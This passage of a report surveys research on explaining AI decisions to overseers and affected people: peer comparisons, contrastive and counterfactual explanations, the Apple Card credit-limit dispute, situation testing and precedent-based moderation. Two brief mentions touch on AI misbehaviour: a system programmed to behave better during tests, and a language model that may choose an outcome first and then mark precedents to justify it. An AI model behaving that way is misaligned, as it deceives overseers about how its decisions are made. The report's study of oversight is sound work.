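Whether the traces improved anyone's understanding is less clear. The screen always showed a combined estimate, such as the $620,200 in the example, and the trace version's estimate was generally the most accurate, so people may have done better by copying it. One student in the formative study checked only whether the adjustments went in a sensible direction, then followed the combined price. But copying may not fully explain the improvement, because linear adjustment also produced better estimates than unadjusted comparables in the test without users, yet it did not help people.

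The experiment also does not show whether comparables are better than feature attribution. Every participant saw comparables, so no group saw only an attribution or only the AI's prediction. Participants also estimated true values rather than judging whether to overrule the AI, and someone can become better at estimating prices without becoming better at recognising which of the AI's predictions are wrong.

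### Experts and hypothetical houses

Zhang and colleagues also interviewed five real estate professionals with three to seven years of valuation experience. All were willing to try AI tools, and one said explanations based on comparables and adjustments would let valuers check a prediction quickly. They liked steps that changed one attribute at a time, because they work the same way. They cared less about monotonicity, since real adjustments often go in both directions. One said a very large adjustment suggests the comparable is not similar enough.

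The hypothetical houses along the trace were more controversial. One expert, who often struggles to find enough comparables, welcomed them as additional reference points. Another distrusted them because they have no real market prices, and thought that basing further adjustments on them could add uncertainty. That objection is sound if the aim is to value the house, because the price of a hypothetical house comes from the model and, unlike a real sale price, is not evidence about the market. But an overseer who wants to know how the model treats size or location needs those model prices. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the display should clearly label these houses as hypothetical.

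### Point and interval counterfactuals

Another house price experiment did include feature attribution. In *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) gave 236 people either no explanation, SHAP scores, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. The point counterfactual was a single altered version of the house that the AI would price €50,000 lower. The interval counterfactual gave a range of values for each feature. The houses came from a synthetic dataset based on the Dutch market, and the AI used ten features.

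Participants first estimated the true prices of 20 houses while seeing the AI's prediction and their assigned explanation. Only those given interval counterfactuals were significantly more accurate than those given no explanation. On a standardised scale, intervals reduced the error by about 0.16, point counterfactuals by 0.12 and SHAP scores by 0.10. The differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract describes intervals as clearly superior.

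For the next 20 houses, participants estimated both the true price and the AI's prediction without first seeing the prediction or an explanation. No group did significantly better than the others on either task. Intervals may therefore have helped people use a prediction they could see without teaching them how the AI would value another house.

In the last 30 trials, participants chose between the AI's estimate and their own. Those given intervals chose the AI's estimate significantly more often than those given no explanation, but only when all ten features were visible. People tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own estimates, so choosing the AI's was often sensible. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the AI's accuracy, so they could not tell whether intervals would also lead people to rely on a worse model.

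## Explaining why the AI chose one option and not another

When an AI chooses among several options, such as treatments for a patient, an overseer can compare the option it chose with one it rejected. Both options belong to the same case, so this comparison needs no peer case. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of comparison with an AI that recommends exercise.

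One of their fictional clients, Natalie, is 62 and retired, exercises little, and wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The AI recommends pilates. A one-sided explanation lists how pilates suits her. That may not satisfy someone who had resistance training in mind, which also builds muscle. The contrastive explanation compares the two: many people would choose resistance training, and it may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

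### Predicting what a person would choose

To produce this explanation, the system has to guess that the person was thinking of resistance training. It uses two scoring models of the same form. For a client $x$ and an exercise $y$, the score is

$$f(x, y) = w^\top g(x, y)$$

where $g(x, y)$ lists how well the exercise fits the client's fitness, goals and preferences, and $w$ gives each of these a weight. One set of weights, $w_e$, comes from the rankings of an expert in kinesiology, the study of human movement. The other, $w_h$, comes from the choices of laypeople who had no AI to help them.

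The exercise with the highest score under the expert's weights is the recommendation (the fact). The foil is the exercise with the highest score under the laypeople's weights, leaving out the recommendation. The system then compares the two, feature by feature, using the expert's weights:

$$\Delta = w_e \circ g(x, y_{\text{fact}}) - w_e \circ g(x, y_{\text{foil}})$$

The symbol $\circ$ means that each weight multiplies its own feature. With invented numbers, Natalie's comparison might look like this:

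| | Pilates | Resistance training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle building | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Flexibility | 4 | 1 | +3 |
| Intensity | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Indoor or outdoor | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 6 | +2 |

The explanation omits features with a difference of zero. GPT-4 describes the remaining differences in prose and adds background facts, such as why pilates improves flexibility. The differences add up to the gap between the two totals, so this is a feature attribution with the rejected option as its baseline. Xu, Chau and Burden used a comparable house in a similar way.

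### Accuracy with the AI and without it

The analysis covered 628 people recruited online. They chose the best of seven exercises for five clients on their own, then for 14 clients with whatever help their group received, then for five more on their own. The simulated AI gave the right answer for 10 of the 14. One group had no AI and another saw one-sided explanations. The other three groups saw the recommendation contrasted with the predicted foil, with a random exercise, or with the exercise they had just chosen.

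| Group | Correct afterwards, without help | Wrong recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – |
| One-sided explanation | 39% | 58% |
| Predicted foil | 47% | 58% |
| Random foil | 41% | 54% |
| Own choice as foil | 43% | 59% |

While the AI was helping, accuracy was 58% with one-sided explanations, 56% with predicted foils and 57% with people's own choices as foils. These differences were not statistically significant.

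The benefit appeared afterwards, when people worked on their own. Those who had seen predicted foils did significantly better than those who had seen one-sided explanations, by 0.35 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60), but on a test of five questions that is less than half a question. They also did better than people who had no AI help, by 0.65 standard deviations, though this comparison is less secure because the researchers excluded people with very low accuracy only from the groups that had AI help. Their advantage over people who had seen random foils was 0.26 standard deviations and was not statistically significant.

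Contrastive explanations did not reduce overreliance. When the AI was wrong, people with AI help were right only 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people without it. Buçinca and colleagues think the choice of foils may explain this. To make the AI's mistakes plausible, they had it recommend the exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose wrongly, and the foil was their next most likely choice. Both options were wrong, and the explanation supported the AI's.

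Better skills might help an overseer catch errors in the long run, but the experiment measured those skills only minutes later, when participants had no AI recommendation to resist.

### A case for and a case against

An explanation can also present both sides and leave the decision to the user. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*. They asked 80 people to each judge whether 20 claims were true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles to be as misleading as possible, and half were false. GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, wrote the explanations from ten retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs. The verdicts in its one-sided explanations were right for 78% of the claims.

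| What people saw | Accuracy where the one-sided explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

Showing both sides raised accuracy by 21 points where the one-sided explanation was wrong, but lowered it by 14 points where it was right. At GPT-3.5's error rate, overall accuracy comes to about 69% with both sides, compared with 74% with one-sided explanations. If the gains and losses stayed the same, showing both sides would raise overall accuracy only with an AI that was wrong more than 40% of the time, so the second side, like the extra bird species, is harder to justify with a better model.

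People often chose whichever side seemed more convincing, which is risky when a language model can argue well for either. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. GPT-3.5 wrote one explanation in which he ranked third and another in which he ranked fifth, and a reader without other information couldn't tell which was right. Sometimes both explanations supported the same verdict because GPT-3.5 had failed to argue for the wrong side. That was a useful clue, but a more capable model might not provide it.

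The Wikipedia paragraphs alone gave 73% accuracy, and two-sided explanations did not significantly improve on them for either kind of claim. However, people needed about 2.5 minutes per claim with the paragraphs, compared with one minute with a one-sided explanation. Adding the explanation to the paragraphs neither saved time nor significantly improved accuracy. Guo and colleagues' proof suggests that the explanation added little for people who had read the paragraphs carefully because GPT-3.5 had drawn on the same text. Only 16 people saw each display, though, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

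In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), all 208 participants could open two source documents beside each AI verdict. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw how agreements and conflicts in the evidence affected the AI's certainty, and a third saw no written explanation. The type of explanation made no significant difference to how often people relied on the AI. Participants used 73% of its correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones, and named the documents as a basis for their decision more often than anything else. Among people without a written explanation, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. An explanation can therefore take the place of checking the evidence, even when it points out conflicts.

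Microsoft's *Contrastive explanations*, a page of design guidance, suggests two-sided explanations to reduce overreliance, but warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a system's actual users. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing reasons against the AI's prediction only when a user's trust is high, to reduce overreliance without making people reject good advice equally often.

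### Shorter explanations for software agents

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) studies programs that choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and preferences. In one example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from a kitchen. A full explanation has six parts, including that a colleague with a coffee machine is out and that the agent prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee. If someone asks why it fetched its own card instead of a colleague's, only two parts remain: its own card was available, and it prefers using that one. The method removes reasons that are irrelevant to the choice between the two actions. The shorter explanation is still faithful because the agent uses these beliefs and preferences to choose.

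In tests on 1,000 randomly generated sets of plans, contrastive explanations reduced length more when the full explanation was longer. Once the full explanation had more than ten parts, the median contrastive explanation stayed about the same length.

Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people, who read six scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. Median trust on a five-point scale was half a point higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones, for both the robot (3.5 against 3.0) and the drone (3.67 against 3.17). But among people who saw no explanation, median trust was 3.33 for the robot and 3.5 for the drone, which did not differ significantly from the medians for either type of explanation. Contrastive explanations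 may only have avoided a loss of trust caused by the longer, full ones.

The evidence on understanding is weaker. Participants rated their own understanding higher with contrastive explanations in only one of six scenarios, which could easily be chance. Winikoff did not test whether participants could predict the agent's behaviour or notice a mistake. Higher trust in a system that is working properly does not show that people would distrust it when it fails.

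### Six styles of explanation

The study by Ahn and colleagues, in which people generally preferred a complete list of causes, covered comparisons with peers as well as with other outcomes. In the loan scenario, the complete explanation listed every factor behind the refusal. The other five compared the applicant with:

- a hypothetical version of herself who would have been approved
- herself two years earlier, when she was approved
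- another customer who was approved
- a similar customer who was also refused, described briefly
- a similar customer who was also refused, described in full

Participants found the complete list harder to sort through than most of the other explanations, but felt it helped them understand the decision best. But when a driving app predicted a late arrival, a comparison with an earlier, punctual trip did about as well, as did a comparison with a healthy person when an AI warned of heart disease.

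The brief comparison with a refused customer came last on every measure. The example may be partly responsible, because the refused customer's credit score was 150 points lower than the applicant's. By a fortiori reasoning, refusing someone with a weaker score does not justify refusing someone with a stronger one.

Some participants favoured explanations that named the factor they already considered decisive. One wrote of unemployment, "There is no other reason that matters." People can therefore rate an explanation highly because it confirms a mistaken belief. The study collected only ratings, so it cannot show which style of explanation gave people the most accurate understanding.

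### Who should choose the foil?

When a reporter asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, he supposedly answered, "Because that's where the money is." Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, use the story to show how an answer can miss the question. Sutton explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the reporter wanted to know why he robbed anything at all.

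In two of Winikoff's scenarios, the contrastive explanation can leave out the reason someone wants to know. In one, a robot flips a pancake with a spatula, and the explanation is that it has a spatula. This answers someone who expected it to toss the pancake in the air, but someone wondering why it flipped the pancake at that moment needs to know that the first side was ready. In the other, a drone with a low battery flies towards a charging station. The foil is charging the battery, so the explanation is that the drone was not yet at the station, with no mention of the low battery. People preferred the full explanation only in these two scenarios.

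Besch and Gerstenberg studied how people work out an unstated foil, using 15 short stories and about 200 participants. People's choices of foil matched what others thought could have happened instead (correlation 0.82) more closely than what others thought was most similar to the actual event (0.62). Methods that simply use the model's closest alternative as the foil may therefore pick one that people don't have in mind. Language models were only partly successful at the same task. With three possible foils per story, GPT-5.2 agreed with the most common human choice in 10 of the 15 stories and Llama-3.1-70B in 12, where guessing would average five. The researchers suggest that chatbot users may need to state the foil.

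A foil can also fit the question and still mislead. Almost any recommendation looks good beside a bad enough alternative. Similarly, Liu and colleagues' simulated person always agreed with the AI when the rival example was a poor match. The foil's label can mislead too. The exercise experiment displayed random foils in the same way as predicted foils, so it presented a randomly selected exercise as one that many people would choose. An overseer has no way to check such a claim.

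One remedy is to use several foils, as the bird experiment did by showing neighbours from rival species. When a user does not state a foil, Winikoff includes every reason that matters for at least one possible foil. This avoids relying on a single guess, but makes the explanation longer again.

Another remedy is to ask users for their own choice first. In the exercise experiment, people who chose first saw an explanation contrasting their choice with the AI's whenever the two differed. They did not learn significantly more than people who saw predicted foils. They did not rate the task as more mentally demanding than other groups did, but they felt less competent, less free in their decisions and less connected to the AI. Earlier studies had found that deciding first makes people less likely to follow wrong advice, but this experiment did not. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that explaining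 why a person's own choice was inferior was especially persuasive. If so, such an explanation could persuade an overseer to abandon a correct answer.

It takes less effort to show the AI's choice first and let the overseer ask about a particular alternative, as Winikoff recommends. But the overseer then has to think of the right alternative after seeing the AI's answer.

### What carries over to peer cases

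One of these findings is useful for designing peer comparisons, which should be shorter if they leave out what the two cases share. The learning result is harder to apply here, because participants read an account of how the two exercises differed. Without such an account, an overseer shown a peer case has to find the important difference, which many people failed to do with the malamute photos.

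Comparing a decision with a rejected option also cannot reveal that the AI treated similar cases differently. In the loan example, approval is the obvious foil to refusal. The explanation would cite the applicant's debts but would not mention the approved customer with the same debts.

A rejected option also doesn't provide independent evidence, because the same model scored both options. If the model that recommended pilates over resistance training to Natalie gives flexibility too much weight, the explanation will repeat the mistake. The overseer would have more reason to investigate if the AI had recommended resistance training to another retiree with Natalie's fitness, goals and preferences.

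## The Apple Card complaints and comparison by the people affected

People affected by an AI's decisions sometimes compare them without the help of an explanation system. Married couples did this with the Apple Card, a credit card Apple launched in August 2019. Goldman Sachs, Apple's partner bank, decided who received a card and how much each customer could borrow.

On 7 November the software developer David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his credit limit was 20 times his wife's, and called the Apple Card a "sexist program". Wieczner and Morris (2019) reported in *Fortune* that her limit was $57.24. According to The Washington Post's *Apple Card algorithm sparks gender bias allegations against Goldman Sachs* (2019), he said that she had the higher credit score and that the bank had refused to raise her limit. MIT Technology Review's *Apple Card is being investigated* recounts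 that Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, replied that his limit was ten times his wife's, although they had no separate bank accounts or assets.

New York's financial regulator opened an investigation. Its head, Linda Lacewell, said that even unintentional bias in an algorithm would break state law, according to Engadget's *New York investigates claims of sexism in Apple Card credit limits (updated)* (2019). Within days of the complaints, Goldman Sachs reviewed both couples' files and raised the wives' limits to match their husbands'. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) adds that the bank dropped a rule that made new customers wait six months before appealing a limit.

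The tweets could not show how common such gaps were. Couples with equal limits had no reason to complain, and a wife with the higher limit would not have supported the claim that the card favored men. Only someone with the bank's records could compare women's and men's limits in general.

### What the regulator found

The department's investigators read several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants. The data ran from the card's launch to the first complaints. The investigators used regression, which can estimate whether women fared worse than men whose other recorded characteristics were the same. They concluded that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes.

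They therefore found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact, the two kinds of discrimination recognised in US lending law. Disparate treatment is the intentional use of a characteristic such as sex. Disparate impact occurs when a policy that looks neutral produces unequal outcomes for a protected group.

An average over 400,000 people can hide unfair decisions about a few of them, so it matters that the investigators also asked the bank to explain its decision about each person who had complained to the department. In every case the bank identified lawful factors, such as credit score, debt, income or missed payments, and the decisions appeared to follow its credit policy. However, this check relied on the bank's own explanations. The department also published no figures from the regression, so outsiders cannot see how similar the outcomes were or which characteristics the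 investigators held equal.

The regulator criticized how Goldman Sachs treated its customers. The bank could explain every disputed decision to the regulator, but it had not explained them to the people who complained. It had rushed to meet a launch date and seemed unprepared for applicants who were surprised by their limits. The regulator thought a quicker appeal process would have made customers feel more fairly treated.

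The couples' comparisons led to a better appeal process and higher credit limits for two women, although the investigators did not find the discrimination the husbands had alleged.

### Why the spouses looked alike to themselves

The couples compared their household finances. Hansson and his wife filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses generally own property in common. Many other complainants also thought that sharing accounts and assets entitled them to the same credit terms as their spouses.

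The bank compared individual credit histories. In some couples, the mortgage was in only one spouse's name. In others, one spouse had several credit cards and a line of credit, while the other had a single card. Lenders use a person's experience with different kinds of debt to predict how they will handle more, so someone with one card can receive worse terms even after paying every bill on time. As with the COMPAS scores, features missing from a comparison can make two consistent decisions look contradictory.

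Income may have mattered less than the couples expected, because the application let people include a spouse's income. Hansson's wife had a higher credit score than he did, but the score she saw may not have been the one the bank used. Credit agencies calculate many different scores, and lenders may combine them with scores of their own.

Marriage also affects who builds a credit history. When someone uses a partner's card as an authorised user, later lenders may give that history less weight than they would for the account holder. The department said that credit scores can reflect past discrimination even when a lender follows the law. Differences between the spouses' credit files may therefore explain the bank's decisions without showing that the result was fair.

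### Situation testing

In discrimination law, situation testing traditionally uses matched pairs of people. For example, a woman and a man with equivalent qualifications apply for the same job, and investigators see whether the employer treats them differently. In 2011 Thanh and colleagues adapted the method to search through existing decisions. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) builds on that version.

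For each woman who complains, the program finds the $k$ most similar women and the $k$ most similar men in the records. It then subtracts the men's refusal rate from the women's:

$$\Delta = p_{\text{women}} - p_{\text{men}}$$

A large positive difference suggests that the bank treats women like her worse than comparable men. Using several peers on each side makes the result less dependent on one unusual person, such as a husband with an exceptionally good credit history.

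Alvarez and Ruggieri's example is a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048 whose loan application the bank rejects. Suppose that the bank also refused eight of the ten women most like her and seven of the ten men most like her. The difference is 10 percentage points. A rough 95% confidence interval is

$$\Delta \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_{\text{women}}(1-p_{\text{women}})}{k}+\frac{p_{\text{men}}(1-p_{\text{men}})}{k}}$$

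which here gives 10 points plus or minus 38. The refusal rates are therefore compatible with no difference at all. More peers would narrow the interval, but they would also be less similar to her. Like individual fairness, the method needs a defensible measure of distance.

In this example the classifier uses only salary and balance, not gender. It must give a woman and a man with identical figures the same answer, so ordinary situation testing will rarely find much discrimination. Any difference in decisions between the two groups of neighbours comes from small differences in their salaries and balances.

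### Changing more than gender

Alvarez and Ruggieri object that the ordinary test ignores how gender affects salaries and savings. If women earn less because of past or present discrimination, a man whose application resembles a woman's may not be a good guide to how the bank would have treated her if she were a man. They take this criticism from the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann. In the first version of their paper, *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023), they contrast changing only gender with also changing whatever needs to change along with it.

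Their method takes the second approach. It requires a causal model, a set of equations describing how each characteristic depends on others. In a simple form, an applicant's salary $X$ is

$$X = f(A) + U$$

where $A$ is gender and $U$ is everything else about the person that affects salary. The program constructs a male version of the applicant in three steps:

1. It works out her personal component $U$ from her actual salary.
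2. It changes $A$ from female to male and leaves $U$ alone.
3. It recalculates her salary from the new $A$ and the old $U$.

It does the same with her account balance. In the example, the male version earns 50,796 and has a balance of 13,852. The program compares the women most like the real applicant with the men most like this hypothetical one. With invented refusal counts, the two tests might give these results:

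| Test | Women refused | Men refused | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: men most like her | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 10 points |
| Counterfactual: men most like her male version | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 60 points |

The interval for the second difference is 60 points plus or minus 35, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

In experiments on synthetic and real data, the counterfactual method found more cases of possible discrimination than the ordinary one. It found some even when the classifier was counterfactually fair, meaning that the complainant and the hypothetical male version of her received the same decision. This can happen in borderline cases, where the bank would also have refused the male version but approved most of the ten men most like him.

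The method also found people who faced discrimination because of a combination of characteristics, such as being a non-white woman. Separate tests for gender and race missed these people. Legal scholars had worried about this gap because the law recognises discrimination on each ground separately but not on the combination.

The additional detections may be wrong, because the result depends on the causal model, and Alvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that there is no ground truth for that model. They describe it as an agreed view of the problem that experts and other interested people should help build. They also assume that no hidden cause affects several characteristics at once, which is hard to check.

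A bank could reply that someone earning 50,796 is more likely to repay than someone earning 35,000, and the counterfactual test does not refute this. The test shows how much of the difference in treatment comes from characteristics that gender influences, but a court or regulator would still have to decide whether the bank may rely on them. For the Apple Card, using the test would mean estimating whether a wife would have had her name on the mortgage if she had been a man. The regulator's comparison of people with equivalent credit characteristics was not designed to do that.

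### How people judge explanations by similar cases

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, in *‘It’s Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage’* (2018), asked people to judge fictional decisions, all unfavourable to the person concerned. In one, an insurer denied its cheapest rate to a 35-year-old driver called Sarah. The case-based explanation described an earlier customer who had a similar driving record and was involved in an accident within a year. The other explanations showed how strongly each factor counted, what Sarah would have to change, or how many people in her age group and other categories had qualified.

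Nineteen people discussed AI decisions in a laboratory study. Some objected to judging a person by what a stranger had done, and one said, "he isn't the same person". In two online experiments, participants then judged how fair the process was, whether the factors used were appropriate and whether the person deserved the outcome.

In one of these experiments, 325 people each saw a single style of explanation, or none, for 12 decisions. The style mostly made no significant difference. In the other, 65 people saw all four styles side by side, as if four lenders or insurers had refused the same person. They rated case-based explanations lower than explanations of what to change, both on the fairness of the process and on the choice of factors. People may therefore dislike case-based explanations mainly when they can see a more useful alternative.

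Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested the same four explanation styles with a real model. They trained it on the Broward County data to predict who would reoffend, and deliberately included race. Each of 160 online participants saw one style and rated the fairness of six predictions from 1 to 7. For two of the six, changing the defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. Half the participants saw a version of the model trained on data the researchers had altered to reduce racial bias.

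The case-based explanations gave the share of identical people in the training data who had the predicted outcome. After the researchers accounted for people's existing views on race and machine learning, these explanations received slightly lower fairness ratings than the two styles that described the whole model (p = 0.06 and 0.08), which is weak evidence of a general dislike.

Participants rated predictions that depended on race as less fair than those that did not, and the size of the gap depended on the explanation. The gap was significantly larger when the explanation described a change that would reverse the prediction than when it listed the factors' weights (p = 0.02). Case-based explanations also seemed to widen the gap compared with weights, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.07). Describing the change helped most with people who already thought using race was unfair, and about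 a third of participants did not think it was.

People can give an explanation low ratings because it exposes a weakness in the prediction. One participant objected that the model had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, of whom little more than half had reoffended, which was a good reason to doubt the prediction. The model's confidence in the predictions that depended on race averaged only 52%, and a nearly even split among similar people showed this. Unlike the explanation naming the change, the split did not show that race had decided these predictions.

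Both experiments used peers differently from how the Apple Card couples did. Sarah learns that Claire had an accident but not what the insurer charged Claire, so she cannot tell whether the insurer treated them alike. The participants also had no decision of their own at stake.

### The argument against case-based explanation

Dodge (2022), in *Position*, went further and argued that designers should generally avoid case-based explanations unless the model itself decides by finding similar cases. One reason was that people dislike them, but people's ratings are often a poor guide to which explanation helps them, as the house price experiments showed. Dodge also cites a more serious problem from an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues, in which examples persuaded people to follow incorrect advice and did not improve their performance. However, the effect of examples depends heavily on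 which peers people see, as the dog and bird photos showed.

Dodge also doubts that distance means much. A small difference can change the decision near the boundary between two outcomes, but not far from it. Two people who look close in the recorded features may also be far apart once missing features are counted. The a fortiori constraint doesn't use distances, so it avoids the first problem, but missing features still affect it.

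Dodge's third objection is that a case-based explanation can contradict the prediction it is meant to support. In 16% of test cases in the 2019 experiment, fewer than half of the people identical to the person being assessed had the predicted outcome. The explanation is then effectively "most people like this did not reoffend, so this person will." Dodge argues that such examples cannot justify a decision, and that counterexamples don't discredit a model, since even one that is right 99.9% of the time makes some mistakes.

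This is a strong objection for an organisation that wants to justify its decisions. But an overseer looking for mistakes can use the contradiction as a reason to investigate, without having to show that the whole model is bad. The objection also concerns examples from training data, not the system's own decisions about other applicants. Dodge does not object to constructed variants, and recommends explaining what change would reverse a decision.

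### What the law lets people compare

American lenders must tell people the principal reasons for refusing them credit, but the New York regulator noted that they need not explain the amount or terms of the credit they grant. A customer who received a card with a very low limit therefore had no right to know why. Even a refused applicant receives only a list of factors. *Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) points out that someone refused for a "high debt-to-income ratio" cannot check the calculation, test whether correcting a disputed debt would help, or see how similar applicants fared.

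European law offers people a comparison with a hypothetical case in which their own data are different. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result might be. The ruling interprets the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and concerns automated decisions.

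Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask an organisation to explain the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision that seriously affected them, and the main elements of that decision. It covers some decisions in which a person also takes part. Credit scoring counts as high-risk. The article does not mention similar cases or changed data.

The right was originally due to apply from August 2026. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026), an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to two later dates. The earlier date, 2 December 2027, covers uses such as credit scoring. But Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties for those systems, so it is less clear whether the right to an explanation has also been postponed.

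### Peers have privacy rights too

None of these rules lets a refused applicant see another customer's file. Hansson and his wife could compare credit limits because they chose to share them with each other. Most people know the financial details of only a few relatives and friends, who are unlikely to be their closest matches in a bank's records.

*Comparative Explanations for Recommendation* (Varasteh, McKinnie and colleagues, 2024) excludes comparisons between users, even for services that recommend music or research papers. Explaining why a system recommended a song to one user and not another reveals something about the other user's tastes. For loans, the details are more sensitive. Removing names may not be enough, because a combination such as birth date, race and location can still identify someone, as Dodge notes.

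A bank can reduce the risk by reporting refusal rates for groups of similar applicants, as situation testing does, although a rate for a very small group could still expose its members. A regulator can examine individual files on everyone's behalf. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice similarly ruled that if a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's protected data, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

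### From explanation to evidence

Stewart argues that people need evidence, as well as reasons, to contest a decision. The argument is based on 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions in 19 countries. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 where they obtained evidence about the system, and in 1 of the 11 where they did not. In four of the cases without this evidence, the organisation had given a detailed explanation, but all four challenges failed.

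These figures do not show that access causes success. Lawyers tend to take cases they can prove, and challengers with strong cases may be more likely to obtain evidence, as Stewart acknowledges. One person coded all the cases and, in borderline ones, counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. Being able to make such claims may itself be a sign of a strong case.

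Stewart proposes letting affected people submit altered versions of their own application and see the results. In an invented example, Maria, a 58-year-old job applicant, scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. Changing her graduation year from 1991 to 2011 raises her score to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. Maria chooses what to test, whereas a company writing a counterfactual explanation can choose a change that makes the company look reasonable. Using variants also avoids the privacy problem of comparing her with real peers. A limit of 50 queries would make it harder to work out how to cheat the system. A dishonest company might still program its system to behave better during tests, so regulators would need to check for that.

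Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough!*, are more sceptical about what such comparisons prove. When a lender gives different answers to two people who should receive the same one, at least one answer is wrong. As in the loan example, that could be the approval, so the conflict does not establish that the lender should reverse the refusal. Similar applicants can also legitimately receive different answers. A lender can approve an 18-year-old and refuse an otherwise identical 17-year-old, who is too young to sign the contract.

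They identify stronger grounds for reversing a decision. An applicant can prove that the lender used incorrect data and that correcting it would change the result. An applicant can also supply relevant facts that the model never considered. A third ground is disagreement among models that the lender had equally good reason to use.

A comparison can help someone find these stronger grounds. If a wife learns that her husband's limit is higher because only he is named on the mortgage, she could show that she has made half the payments for years. The bank might then raise her limit because of her own record, regardless of what it had decided about him.

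Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave aside complaints about discrimination, which their standard suits less well. Someone who believes a bank treats women worse than men is objecting to the difference itself. Showing that the bank should have given the man less credit would not answer that complaint, because it would confirm that the bank had favoured him.

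## Past decisions as guides for content moderators and language models

Most of the peer cases discussed so far help someone judge a decision an AI has already made. A person or a language model can also consult past cases while deciding, as the Dutch police's web shop checker does. An overseer can then look up those cases, but needs to know whether the decision depended on them.

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) tested this approach on moderating online comments. Moderators usually work from written guidelines, but people interpret these differently, and communities leave many of their norms unwritten. Past decisions might convey those norms better.

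### Choosing precedents before deciding

Chen and Zhang's method has three steps:

1. A program retrieves the 15 past cases whose text is closest in meaning to the new comment.
2. A person or a language model marks each of them as a precedent or as not applicable. A precedent is similar enough to support the same decision in the new case.
3. The program adopts the most common decision among the marked precedents. If there is a tie, it follows the closest case.

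If nobody marks any precedent, the program treats all 15 cases as tied, so it follows the closest one. Horty's formal model of precedent would leave the decision open.

Chen and Zhang recruited 35 Reddit users to decide whether comments in their own communities should stay up, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the moderators' decision. Another 60 people rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. They all said they had seen toxic posts, and some had also been targets of them. The correct rating was the average given earlier by people with the same experience. Some participants used past cases to decide, and others used written guidelines. GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, did the same tasks with both methods.

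The table shows how many percentage points more accurate the decisions were with precedents than with guidelines.

| Community or group | Gain for people | Gain for the model |
|---|---|---|
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |
| Had seen toxic posts | 16.7 | 23.6 |
| Had seen and been targets of toxic posts | 19.1 | 20.8 |

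These are large gains, but some of the samples were tiny. The r/Coronavirus result for people covers only ten comments, with about three people using each method. Chen and Zhang suspect that precedents helped less on r/AmItheAsshole because its moderators are lenient about ambiguous comments. The moderation precedents came from the same moderators whose decisions counted as correct, so the method can reproduce a community's habits well even if those habits are unfair.

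Seeing the precedents was not enough to improve people's decisions in most groups. After marking the cases, participants gave their own verdict, which did not have to follow the marked precedents. In the four groups where the method worked, these verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of people using guidelines. Accuracy improved only when the program calculated the decision from participants' marks. On r/AmItheAsshole the reverse happened, and participants' own verdicts were 20 points more accurate than those of people using guidelines.

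The marks also give an overseer a record. If two moderators disagree, they can see which precedents each accepted. But the model's instructions included the outcome of each past case, so the model could have chosen an outcome first and then marked the cases that supported it.

### Separating a precedent's outcome from its facts

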